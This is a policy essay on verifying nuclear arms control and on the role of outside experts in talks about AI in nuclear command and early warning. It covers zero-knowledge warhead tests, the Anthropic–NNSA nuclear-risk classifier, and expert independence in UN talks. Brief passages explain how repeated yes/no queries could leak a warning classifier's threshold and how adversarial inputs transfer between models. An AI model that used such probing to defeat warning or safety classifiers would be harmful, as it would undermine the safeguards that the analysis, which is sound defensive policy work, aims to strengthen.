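For the exercise, Britain and Norway built an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows only whether it passes a test. After the Black Sea experiment of 1989, American weapons scientists had reportedly worked out the general type of a Soviet warhead from its gamma rays. An information barrier should prevent this, because nobody sees the measurements. It works in five steps:

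1. The host declares what is in a sealed container, and the two sides agree on the gamma-ray energies that would confirm it.
2. A germanium detector next to the container records the energies of the gamma rays coming out.
3. A program compares them with the agreed criteria.
4. A green light shows that the declared material is present. A red light shows that it is absent or that there is too little of it.
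5. The device deletes the measurements.

The host has to be sure that such a device does not secretly store or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host has not wired it to always show green. Watching the device work cannot settle either question. In the Norwegian exercise the light was correctly green all four times, but a rigged device would have given the same result.

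The two countries therefore designed the device together, and each built a copy from ordinary commercial components. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. If the host did not know which modules they would pick, tampering with any of them would risk discovery. After the measurement, the inspectors could examine everything except the module that had processed the data, presumably because it might still contain traces of the data.

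This kind of checking depends on the device being simple. A program that looks for a few known gamma-ray energies can be short enough for both sides to read in full. But such a simple test can't distinguish a bomb from a lump of plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom wanted to add tests for the grade and mass of the material, and acknowledged that each addition would make the device more complicated.

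### Comparing warheads without recording their secrets

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that never produces the secret measurement. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The inspectors have a reference warhead they trust and want to know whether a second warhead is identical to it. A beam of neutrons passes through each one to a detector behind it. Suppose that, at one position, a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through (an invented figure). Before the test, the host secretly loads that position of the detector with a count of 700, so the total comes to 1,000. The host chooses a count for every other position so that a genuine warhead produces a total of 1,000 there too. If the warhead is genuine, the inspectors see a uniform picture and learn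 nothing about its shape.

If a fake lets 400 neutrons through at the first position, the total there is 1,100 instead of 1,000. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, so the extra 100 would stand out, and a pattern of such errors would expose the fake.

The host could try to cheat by loading a detector with 600 to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two detectors, and the inspectors randomly choose which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the other object. A detector prepared for the fake gives a uniform picture only if it ends up behind the fake, so the host has a 50% chance of getting away with it in a single round. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, the chance is about one in 1,000. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, misinterprets a uniform picture as a 50% probability that the objects are identical.

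*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that confirmed key parts of the method. The detectors contained droplets of superheated liquid, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. These detectors need no electronics, which removes one of the main worries about information barriers. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes a related technique that uses slower neutrons and focuses on the warhead's fissile material. It was tested only in computer simulations.

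None of these methods solves the initialisation problem. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that every such comparison depends on the reference object being authentic. Inspectors might take their reference from a deployed missile chosen at random, on the assumption that a state would not arm its missiles with fake warheads.

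Many more countries now work on these problems together. In December 2014 the US State Department announced the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which it founded with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Arms Control Today's *State Dept., NTI Partner on Verification* reports a department official's statement that the department had never before worked with an outside body to bring in such a range of expertise from states without nuclear weapons. Officials from more than 25 countries attended the first meeting, 23 of them from such states, according to NTI's *More than 25 States Attend Inaugural Meeting of International Partnership*. NTI's *IPNDV Convenes in Budapest for Working Meeting* shows that the partnership was still meeting in September 2023.

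NTI, an outside organisation, recommended an official forum in its own reports and then helped to run it. This gave NTI a say in what governments worked on, but no access to anyone's warheads.

### Reviewers with access to secrets

Some outsiders have seen the real systems, usually at the request of their own government or parliament. In 1990 a committee of the US House of Representatives had three physicists examine the safety of American warheads. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, the published extract of their report, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) noted that safety concerns had already led the government to take some short-range missiles off its alert bombers. They also wanted permanent "red teams" to challenge the design of every weapon and go directly to the secretaries of defence and energy if the designers disagreed. The British government then told its own warhead safety review to consider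 the American findings, according to Hansard (1991), and the report would have been much less useful to those reviewers if it had been entirely secret.

The most relevant example for NC3 is the American fail-safe review of 1990 to 1992. Fail-safe measures are safeguards against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney set up an advisory committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, to examine whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and still carry out a valid order. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) says that three working groups and five study groups assisted the committee, which heard from authorities outside government, used red teams and took account of dissenting views. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, calls the reviewers "semi-independent"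 because they had classified access but did not belong to the nuclear organisations they were reviewing.

According to Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, the committee came up with more than 50 steps. The public has only a censored version of the committee's report. The readable parts discuss coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, devices to destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, and a shared glossary of command terms with Russia. A paragraph on China is blacked out. The best-documented result is that the navy had added coded control devices to its missile submarines by 1996 or 1997. Little is known about what became of the destruct devices or most of the recommendations on NC3.

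Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for 2022. In a policy document that year, the Pentagon said it would include the systems that warn of an attack and assess it, which are the subject of much of the concern about AI. The review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. A year later Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed, which suggests that even specialists knew little about the review. The government has published none of the findings.

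NTI worked with Congress to bring about the second review and now promotes such reviews in other countries. In 2026 it called for reviews that take account of AI. Officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan have attended its workshops, but only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. Berghofer writes that France has its own safeguards, set out in its defence code, and tends to reject the term "fail-safe". Britain has an official group that audits weaknesses in its nuclear deterrent, but says very little about the group.

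Reviewers with access can also talk to the people who operate the systems. *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2014) drew on visits to all US Navy and Air Force nuclear forces in the United States and to three locations in Europe. A similar visit to a warning centre could show whether officers check the software's output or just accept it, which inspecting the code would not reveal.

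Studies can be hard to publish even when they contain nothing secret. The National Academies at first released only a shortened version of a study on the risks of nuclear war, because the full text contained unclassified information that the US government restricts. Reviewers with clearances are more restricted, because they cannot tell a foreign delegation what they have seen.

### A company's model in a top-secret setting

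In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear warheads, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The outsiders supplied the system and officials tested it, the reverse of what external experts on NC3 would want.

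After a year of tests, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA could not share its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, NNSA officials wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level the company was allowed to see. Anthropic's staff used the list to build the classifier and wrote hundreds of harmful and harmless test prompts. The officials then checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right answers, and the company refined the classifier.

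In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Almost three quarters of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, whereas such conversations are rare in real use. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4%. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic says that it still works well, but has not given an error rate for real use.

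The division of labour would suit talks on NC3 better than the classifier would. Officials could describe in general terms what a warning program has to recognise, outsiders could write test cases, and the officials could then say whether the expected answers were realistic.

### What would carry over to warning software

A surrogate system, such as the Odin bomb, is an unclassified stand-in that resembles a secret system closely enough for outsiders to test methods on it. For early warning, engineers could build a mock centre with simulated satellite and radar data, two classifiers and a written procedure for the duty officers. No government seems to have published such a test for AI in NC3.

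A state without nuclear weapons could host the exercise, and American and Chinese specialists could take turns as operators and inspectors. The organisers could run 20 rounds and hide a fault in half of them, such as training data that both classifiers share. They could then count how many faults the inspectors found and how many sound systems the inspectors rejected. The report on the Norwegian exercise mentions opportunities to cheat but no attempts, so the inspectors' high confidence is hard to interpret.

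Outsiders would not know how closely the surrogate resembled any real warning centre. Officials could privately compare the two and say which results would not apply to the real centre, without explaining why.

Governments could also share test methods and keep the results secret. The United States already publishes some of its methods. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* finds public evidence of systematic NC3 testing, but the performance figures are classified. It adds that AI will require measures beyond those in current American rules. External experts could develop such measures on a surrogate, and each government could then apply them to its own system and announce only that it had done so.

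Yes-or-no declarations would tell the other side more. A government could simply declare that its two warning channels share no training data, and others would have to take its word for it. A software version of the information barrier could add some evidence. A sealed computer would run an agreed set of harmless test alerts through both classifiers and show green if the second repeated fewer than one in a hundred of the first one's false alarms. Both sides would have to inspect the computer and the short program that counts the errors, but nobody would need to read the classifiers. The three requirements that physicists set for an ideal warhead test also apply here:

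| Requirement | Warhead test | Test for shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Passes every genuine warhead | Passes every pair of classifiers within the agreed limit |
| Soundness | Raises an alarm for every fake | Fails every pair over the limit |
| Information security | Reveals only "genuine" or "fake" | Reveals only "pass" or "fail" |

Protecting secrets would be harder than it looks, because inspectors could combine small answers to infer them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between about a million possibilities. If inspectors could submit simulated missile exhausts one at a time and see whether each set off an alarm, they could halve the range of possible brightness thresholds with each attempt. After ten attempts, they would know the threshold to within a thousandth of the original range. The report on the Norwegian exercise suggests that a host agree to requests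 only in principle until it has seen all of them, since harmless facts can become sensitive in combination. For warning software, the two sides would have to fix all the test alerts in advance and show a single result for the whole set.

### Where software differs from a warhead

A red light in a warhead test suggests that the host is cheating, but in a test for shared errors it would reveal a weakness in the host's warning system to a rival. A government would therefore agree to a test for shared errors only if it had already passed the same test in private.

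An attacker who knows that a classifier overlooks missiles on a certain path can use that path, whereas knowing that a bomb contains plutonium does not help anyone disable it. The most useful findings of an outside review are therefore those a government has most reason to keep secret. A very realistic surrogate could also help an attacker practise, since machine-learning researchers have often found that an input designed to fool one model also fools others trained on similar data.

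Plutonium also gives off gamma rays of the same energies year after year, and inspectors need to follow a warhead only until it is dismantled and stored. The Norwegian seals had to last for days, and some still came loose. Warning software stays in service for years, and its owner has legitimate reasons to change it, such as a new type of missile or a security flaw. Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the version they tested, a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. They could later check, without reading a file, that it was the same, but they could not confirm that the warning centre was running it, which is the initialisation problem again. A ban on updates would leave known faults in place, so the two sides would have to repeat the test after every change. Even unchanged software can become more dangerous if the centre has fewer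 officers checking its alarms, which the hash would not show.

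## Who chooses the experts, and how independent are they?

An outside expert can test warning software on a surrogate system or, with a security clearance, examine the real one. The result is useful in talks only if the other side believes it, which depends partly on who chose the expert and who pays them. Governments also decide which outsiders to admit to the talks. In UN talks on cyber security and on autonomous weapons, a few states have used procedural rules to keep many outsiders out.

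### Five parts of independence

People who call an expert independent may mean any of five things:

- Appointment: nobody with a stake in the answer chose the expert or can dismiss them.
- Pay: the expert's salary and grants do not come from anyone with such a stake.
- Access: the expert can get the necessary information without relying on the goodwill of the government or company under review.
- Freedom to publish: nobody can stop the expert from publishing a finding, or edit it first.
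- Nationality: the expert's own government is not a party to the dispute and cannot punish them for what they say.

Appointment depends on the body that the expert joins. Pay, access and freedom to publish depend mainly on the expert's employer.

| Candidate | Who pays | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | A university, often with grants from governments or foundations | Usually public sources only | Wide, unless a grant restricts it |
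| AI company employee | A company that may sell to armed forces | The company's own models and test results | Usually needs the employer's permission |
| Weapons-laboratory scientist | A government | Secret systems, within limits | Government review comes first |
| Retired officer | A pension, sometimes consulting fees | Memory of secret systems, which goes out of date | A lasting duty to keep secrets |
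| Think-tank researcher | Grants from governments, companies or foundations | Usually public sources and interviews | Wide, but the next grant may depend on the funder |

Academics are the freest to publish, but governments pay for much of their research. Toni Erskine, a professor of international relations in Australia, spoke at the Nobel laureates' assembly near Rome in July 2026 and took part in discussions on drafting its declaration. Her talk drew on "Defence-funded research", according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly*. Australia has no nuclear weapons to protect, but it is a close ally of the United States, which might matter to a Chinese delegate. But the declaration called for a treaty on AI in nuclear command, and an American ally's defence ministry is unlikely to have paid anyone to call for that.

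Staff of AI companies know how the newest models fail, sometimes before anyone else does. Jason Pruet of OpenAI sat on the assembly's panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems, according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). His employer has a commercial interest in military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships from 2024 in which defence contractors, including Anduril, planned military uses of the most advanced models. OpenAI was Anduril's partner. Such an interest matters little on a public panel that decides nothing, but it would matter a great deal on a body that rated models for use in decision support, because a rating could help or hurt the employer's sales.

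Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) lists "AI industry representatives" separately from "AI workers concerned with the current development of AI". An advisory body would need to make the same distinction. Industry representatives can promise their company's cooperation but will defend its interests. Concerned employees may be more candid, though they may lose their jobs for speaking out.

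Think tanks often depend on grants. Saltini's 2023 study of AI in NC3 for the European Leadership Network was part of a project that the US State Department's arms control bureau supported, according to the network's summary. Russia or China could use this support to dismiss her findings. Her recommendations went beyond American policy, however. Like Washington, she wanted official talks to concentrate on human control, but she also asked all five nuclear-weapon states to agree quickly to a moratorium on high-risk models in NC3, which Washington had not proposed.

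Weapons-laboratory scientists fail most of the tests of independence, but they can still be useful because they know the systems and everyone knows whose interests they serve. Retired officers are harder to classify. Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, no longer takes orders, but if he assessed American warning systems he would be judging the work of former colleagues.

No expert passes every test of independence, so the mix of members matters more than the independence of any one of them. If one ministry pays two experts and both reach the same conclusion, the second opinion adds little, because the same pressure could have produced both. A test result signed by both an OpenAI engineer and a Chinese academic is harder to dismiss, because few interests would push both of them towards the same mistake.

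### Chinese and Russian experts

In China, universities and the main institutes that study arms control are state bodies with Communist Party committees, so a Chinese expert usually fails the tests of appointment and pay. In Russia, the state also funds most of the institutes, and speaking freely can carry severe risks. In 2004 a Moscow court sentenced Igor Sutyagin, an arms control researcher, to 15 years in prison for treason. He said he had used only published sources.

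Organisers can instead invite experts who work outside their home countries. The Rome panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems included Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy who works for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. None of the seven panellists came from a Chinese or Russian institution. Experts who move abroad can publish more freely but probably have less influence on officials at home. Velikhov was useful to the American seismologists of the 1980s because he was close to Gorbachev.

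Experts who work in Beijing or Moscow can realistically be independent only in the sense that they are free to report a technical result their government did not expect. Soviet scientists had that freedom in 1958, when they accepted Western data on how far sound waves from an explosion could be detected. A Chinese engineer could probably report how often two public classifiers repeat each other's false alarms, and the engineer's independence would hardly matter because an American could rerun the test. But no one should expect the same engineer to announce that China's warning centre breaks a promise of human control, and an American weapons scientist with a clearance could not say that about an American centre either.

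### Admission to the UN cyber talks

The United Nations has discussed the security of computer networks since 1998. From 2004 the General Assembly appointed a series of small groups of governmental experts. The process split in 2019, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The United States sponsored another small group, while Russia sponsored a working group open to all UN members. A second open group met from 2021 to 2025.

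The second group let companies, universities and civil society organisations apply for accreditation, but any single state could block an applicant. In 2022 it accredited 54 of 86 applicants, in addition to 17 organisations that already had UN consultative status, according to Digital Watch's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. CADE's article of the same title reports that states vetoed Microsoft and the World Economic Forum, and that 28 organisations wrote to the chair in protest. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Industry Perspective Rejected* adds that states vetoed teams that respond to cyberattacks.

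Although a state had kept Microsoft out of the talks, the company still had an indirect route to the delegates, because it helps to pay for research written for them. Microsoft funds UNIDIR's security and technology programme, along with Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, edited by Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), is that programme's long study of the same working group. It names its funders and concentrates on what states said, leaving most of the outsiders' contribution to later research, so there is no sign that Microsoft used the study to air its grievance.

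The working group's successor is a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. UNODA publishes its rules for outsiders:

- One state's objection is enough to block an applicant. The state must tell the chair that it objects, but need not give a reason.
- The chair may consult the objecting state for up to three months. The body can then admit the applicant only by consensus, so the objecting state has to give way.
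- Accredited organisations may attend the main sessions and speak in a slot reserved for them. Only states negotiate and decide.
- Outsiders must keep their contributions technical, objective and "apolitical".

The first round of applications ran from 7 to 30 April 2026. Eight states objected to applicants, and none withdrew its objections after talks with the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, according to her remarks in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, count 50 blocked organisations, 43 of which Russia had objected to. They disclose that their own organisations were among those blocked. The European Union's totals in the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) are lower, possibly because they leave out applicants with consultative status, but neither source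 explains the difference.

| Round and source | Applicants | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Digital Watch | 86 | 32 | 37% |
| 2026, Hakmeh and Kaspar | 92 | 50 | 54% |
| 2026, EEAS | 70 | 43 | 61% |

States that object to applicants can argue that some are not independent, though they rarely do so in public. China has complained of "politicized NGOs", according to a Digital Watch summary of the earlier talks. The EU's main example of an unfairly blocked applicant was the EU Institute for Security Studies, an EU agency. On the tests of appointment and pay, Russia could fairly say that the institute is not independent of opposing governments in the talks. But Russia also blocked universities and security companies in several parts of the world, and because the rules do not require states to give reasons, nobody can check whether it applied a consistent standard. Hakmeh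 and Kaspar argue that poorer states lose most when experts are blocked, because rich states can consult their own companies and researchers.

During the negotiations on these rules, Canada and Chile proposed a majority vote as a last resort when consensus failed, and a group of 41 states supported them, according to interface, a European think tank. Interface wanted objecting states to give specific reasons. The final rules included neither idea.

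The dispute has moved to smaller working groups, whose first meetings the UN scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. States can nominate experts to a pool of speakers who would brief these groups. Canada and its allies say other outsiders may also take part. Iran wants the accreditation rules to apply there too, and Russia wants states to approve each outside speaker, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Global Partners Digital (2026), one of the blocked organisations, and its co-signatories asked for a transparent way of choosing the experts in the pool.

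Governments can get blocked specialists admitted by nominating them as speakers or putting them on their own delegations, as Hakmeh and Kaspar suggest. But the specialists are then chosen by a government, so their appointment is no longer independent. Under the rules, the Global Mechanism sets no precedent for other UN bodies, but if governments copied it for talks on AI in NC3, one nuclear-armed state could keep out every machine-learning laboratory it disliked. A state could also use the ban on political contributions to object to technical points. For example, if an expert said that two minutes are too short for an officer to check an alarm, a state with a two-minute procedure might well call that political.

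### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons use sensor data to choose and attack targets without further human input. States discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. From 2014 to 2016, the parties invited specialists in robotics, law and ethics to speak at informal meetings, where the diplomats did not have to reach agreement. At the first meeting, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that such weapons might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and his colleague Noel Sharkey argued against the weapons.

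The convention's Fifth Review Conference then created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 (UNODA, *Final report*, 2025). All parties to the convention could attend, so most of the "experts" were diplomats, military lawyers and officers. The next review conference, in 2021, ended without progress after eight years of talks. Japan and the United States were among the countries that blocked movement towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021).

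The parties have also disagreed about outsiders' participation. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting unless the rules restricted observers, so the meeting had to go ahead informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024). Reaching Critical Will reports that the following year's meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

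The expert group did better than the annual meetings. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, it adopted a report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The report sets out elements for an international instrument but leaves open whether it would be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed opening negotiations, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story in Mint.

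The Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026. States gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", the conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure again forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

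Campaigners accuse the opponents of using expert talks to delay. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate on states "weaponizing" consensus, and argues that more than a decade of expert discussion had already clarified the main issues. Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher, complained after the conference that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year". He founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI, so he is not neutral.

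The charge is stronger for 2026 than for the earlier years, because once the expert group had agreed on the elements of an instrument, lack of technical work was a poor reason not to negotiate. But the consensus rule already allowed opponents to block a treaty without expert talks. Further study only made their refusal look more constructive. The talks also gave supporters of a treaty a text that all the parties had accepted and that a majority could take to another forum.

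### Do experts change what governments want?

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas proposed a more hopeful theory about experts, based on what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share the values behind their work, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to see. Leaders facing a complicated new problem may not know what is in their own interest, so they ask specialists. The specialists define the problem, and some take government posts. If members of one network advise several governments, those governments may come to want similar things.

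Emanuel Adler applied this to the ABM Treaty in the same year. He traces the idea that missile defences speed up an arms race to American scientists and strategists of the late 1950s and the 1960s. They disagreed about much else, but Adler describes them as factions with enough common ground to oppose their rivals. The American government adopted the idea as a basis for negotiation, and the idea spread to the Soviet Union through official and unofficial contacts. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it when the US defence secretary put it to him in 1967, but in 1972 his government signed the treaty, which limited each side to two defensive sites.

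The chronology also fits a simpler explanation than Adler's. Between 1967 and 1972 the United States began to build its own missile defences, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear an expensive race against better technology. They might have signed the treaty for that reason and used the scientists' theory to explain the decision. Adler himself gives politicians an important part, since the American government had to choose these experts' ideas over their rivals'.

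Sceptics say that this choice explains most of the influence. A government can appoint experts who already agree with it, ignore the others, or order another study when it doesn't want to decide. In the test ban talks after 1958, each side's scientists ended up defending the figures that suited their government. Some kinds of evidence would help to tell the two explanations apart:

| What to look for | If experts changed the policy | If the government used the experts |
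|---|---|---|
| Timing | The position moves soon after a finding, while weapons, costs and leaders stay the same | The position moves when costs or leaders change |
| Unwelcome findings | The government accepts some of them | It accepts only findings that suit it |
| After the experts answer | It goes on to the next decision | It asks for more study of the same question |
| Choice of experts | It keeps some who disagree with it | It replaces or blocks them |
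| Private records | Officials cite the finding before they decide | Officials cite it only afterwards |

Comparing countries can also help. In earlier research on pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas found that governments took stronger measures where marine scientists had gained influence inside the administration. But the governments that hired these scientists may have already cared about pollution, so the order of events matters here too.

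On the public evidence, the autonomous weapons talks since September 2026 look more like the right-hand column, because states responded to an agreed expert text by asking for two more years of work. Russia's objections in the cyber talks also seem to fit that column. Historians need more of the Soviet records to settle the ABM case. An easier test for future talks on AI in NC3 would be to ask each government, before a study starts, which result would change its policy. A government that cannot name one probably does not intend to use the study.

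Specialists on AI in NC3 also probably do not form an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Most share the policy goal of human control, but they disagree on some beliefs about causes, as the Normandy conveners' conflicting accounts of neural networks showed. They also have no agreed standard of evidence for judging a warning system.

### Should AI researchers lead?

Fujimoto and Benz want to build such a community. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. In a position paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, they argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before but is not ready for military AI, so AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research.

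Fujimoto and Benz's best evidence concerns verification. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Methods for working out what happens inside a neural network are not yet good enough to convince all specialists, let alone rival governments. Diplomats cannot solve this, so the case for more technical research is strong.

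This does not mean that AI researchers should lead. They know how models fail, but not which alerts a duty officer sees or what a government would accept in a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz's paper contains two errors that a specialist in nuclear policy would probably have caught. It says Petrov disobeyed procedure by not notifying the Soviet leadership, although he did report the alarm to his superiors, as a false one. It also defines military AI arms control as diplomatic agreements that limit dangerous uses, but then gives as a prominent example a scheme in which states sabotage each other's AI projects, which is deterrence and needs no agreement.

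Two of their research proposals would also be of limited use for NC3. The first is to monitor the computing power used for military AI, on the hypothesis, which they admit needs testing, that more computing power means more risk. This may well be false in early warning, where two small classifiers can share the same errors while using very little computing power. The second is to let advanced AI models take part in expert communities that span rival states. A model made by an American company would have trouble with every part of independence except, perhaps, freedom from dismissal, and a Chinese delegation would have no reason to accept it as a colleague.

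Fujimoto and Benz are more cautious in the body of the paper than in its main claim. They concede that the time for AI arms control "may not be now" and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. They also recommend that AI specialists learn how arms control experts think about deterrence and verification, and that both groups agree on a set of facts and state openly where they disagree.

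They say little about who these leading researchers would work for. They note that private companies dominate AI and that contractors have signed up several of them, but do not ask whether a company's staff can lead research on limiting its military products. They cite a proposal for building consensus that is modeled on the UN's climate panel. Governments nominate that panel's scientists and approve its summary line by line, so AI researchers who followed its example would still need governments to choose them.

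## Which arrangements have been proposed for AI and nuclear command, and which could work?

Most published proposals for talks on AI in NC3 include a role for technical experts. They usually specify a forum or restriction but leave unclear who would choose the experts and what the experts would provide to the negotiators.

### Where to hold the talks

In July 2024, delegates preparing for the NPT review conference disagreed about most things but widely supported more discussion of AI. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, Rand (2024) warned them against starting that discussion there. Her main worry is linkage, in which a government makes progress on one issue depend on another. Russia had already refused arms control talks because of the war in Ukraine. A state might similarly refuse to discuss AI in its command system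 until a rival gave up missiles that threaten its forces.

Rand proposes a separate forum, modelled on the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, where AI specialists would join strategists and policymakers. Its findings would later go to the NPT meetings and the P5 Process. She would begin with narrow subjects, such as software that analyses satellite images to verify an agreement, and leave NC3 for later because it is more contentious and harder to define. The participants would also develop a shared technical vocabulary and agree on how to evaluate AI for a particular use.

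Rand's model, the autonomous weapons group, has a mixed record. The group, made up mostly of diplomats and officers, took almost ten years to agree on elements for an international instrument. Rand acknowledges that it had failed to agree on definitions, which is one of her reasons for choosing narrower subjects. She does not say who would appoint the AI specialists.

Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, accepts that Rand's caution has merit but wants to keep the subject in the NPT. States with and without nuclear weapons meet there, and she fears that the treaty will fall behind the technology if its members avoid AI to protect consensus. She proposes starting with technical uses that threaten nobody's security, mainly AI in the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material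 to weapons. If governments cooperated on that, they might later be willing to discuss AI more broadly.

Rand and Alvira therefore recommend similar first subjects for different forums. An agreement on safeguards software would reveal little about NC3, because the agency inspects civilian material in states that have consented, and nobody inspects warning centres. But engineers from rival states would practise agreeing on how to test a classifier. Alvira hoped to begin at the 2026 review conference, which failed for reasons unrelated to AI, and that failure supports Rand's point about linkage.

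SIPRI researchers reached different conclusions about a dedicated forum in two 2025 papers. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, March 2025) said that a standalone platform could eventually be a valuable step. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, October 2025) called a dedicated forum "not realistic" because the nuclear-armed states distrust one another and differ greatly in how far they have adopted military AI.

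The two SIPRI papers differ less than this suggests, since both put informal talks first. The March paper suggests track 1.5 and track 2 meetings. The October paper suggests developing ideas at the REAIM summits and in Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, a programme started by the United States in which officials from more than 40 states, including some nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, meet informally. The P5 or a new UN expert group could then take up the results. The October paper also suggests a UN study to find out from governments which risks worry them most.

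SIPRI's researchers expect outsiders to play a smaller part than in other talks on military AI, because governments let so few people near nuclear weapons. According to the March paper, companies and independent experts can advise on the main risks and contribute technical knowledge "outside the most sensitive elements" of nuclear programmes. The paper also suggests that allies such as Australia, Britain and the United States first agree on how to test AI. That would probably be quicker than talks between rivals, but China and Russia might see the result as a Western standard.

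### A moratorium and firebreaks

Other proposals focus on what states should give up. In 2023, Saltini proposed a moratorium for the European Leadership Network. It would stop the P5 from putting the riskiest models, especially large language models, into the parts of NC3 where a failure would do most harm. The moratorium would last until such models were "entirely interpretable" and their technical risks were solved. Researchers may never fully meet that condition, so the moratorium could become a permanent ban. Saltini also leaves open who would judge whether a model met it.

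She divides the remaining work between officials and outsiders. For less risky models, American officials would discuss human control and overreliance on automation with their Chinese and Russian counterparts. Track 2 groups, with help from companies, would work out how to ensure human oversight in practice and how to test a system's reliability. This is one of the clearest divisions of labour in the proposals, because outsiders can study their questions without access to secrets.

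Saltini also wants NPT members to hear from companies and universities, and wants the P5 to create a joint laboratory where they would red-team their own AI applications together, with specialists trying to make the systems fail. Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to let their rivals attack their real warning software, but they might all agree to attack a substitute system.

The Arms Control Association, an American non-governmental organisation, wants governments to install "firebreaks", barriers that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation without human approval. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) gives two examples: states would keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from the authority to launch, and they would not use AI to select nuclear targets. Kimball, the association's director, presented the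 idea at the Nobel laureates' assembly in July 2026.

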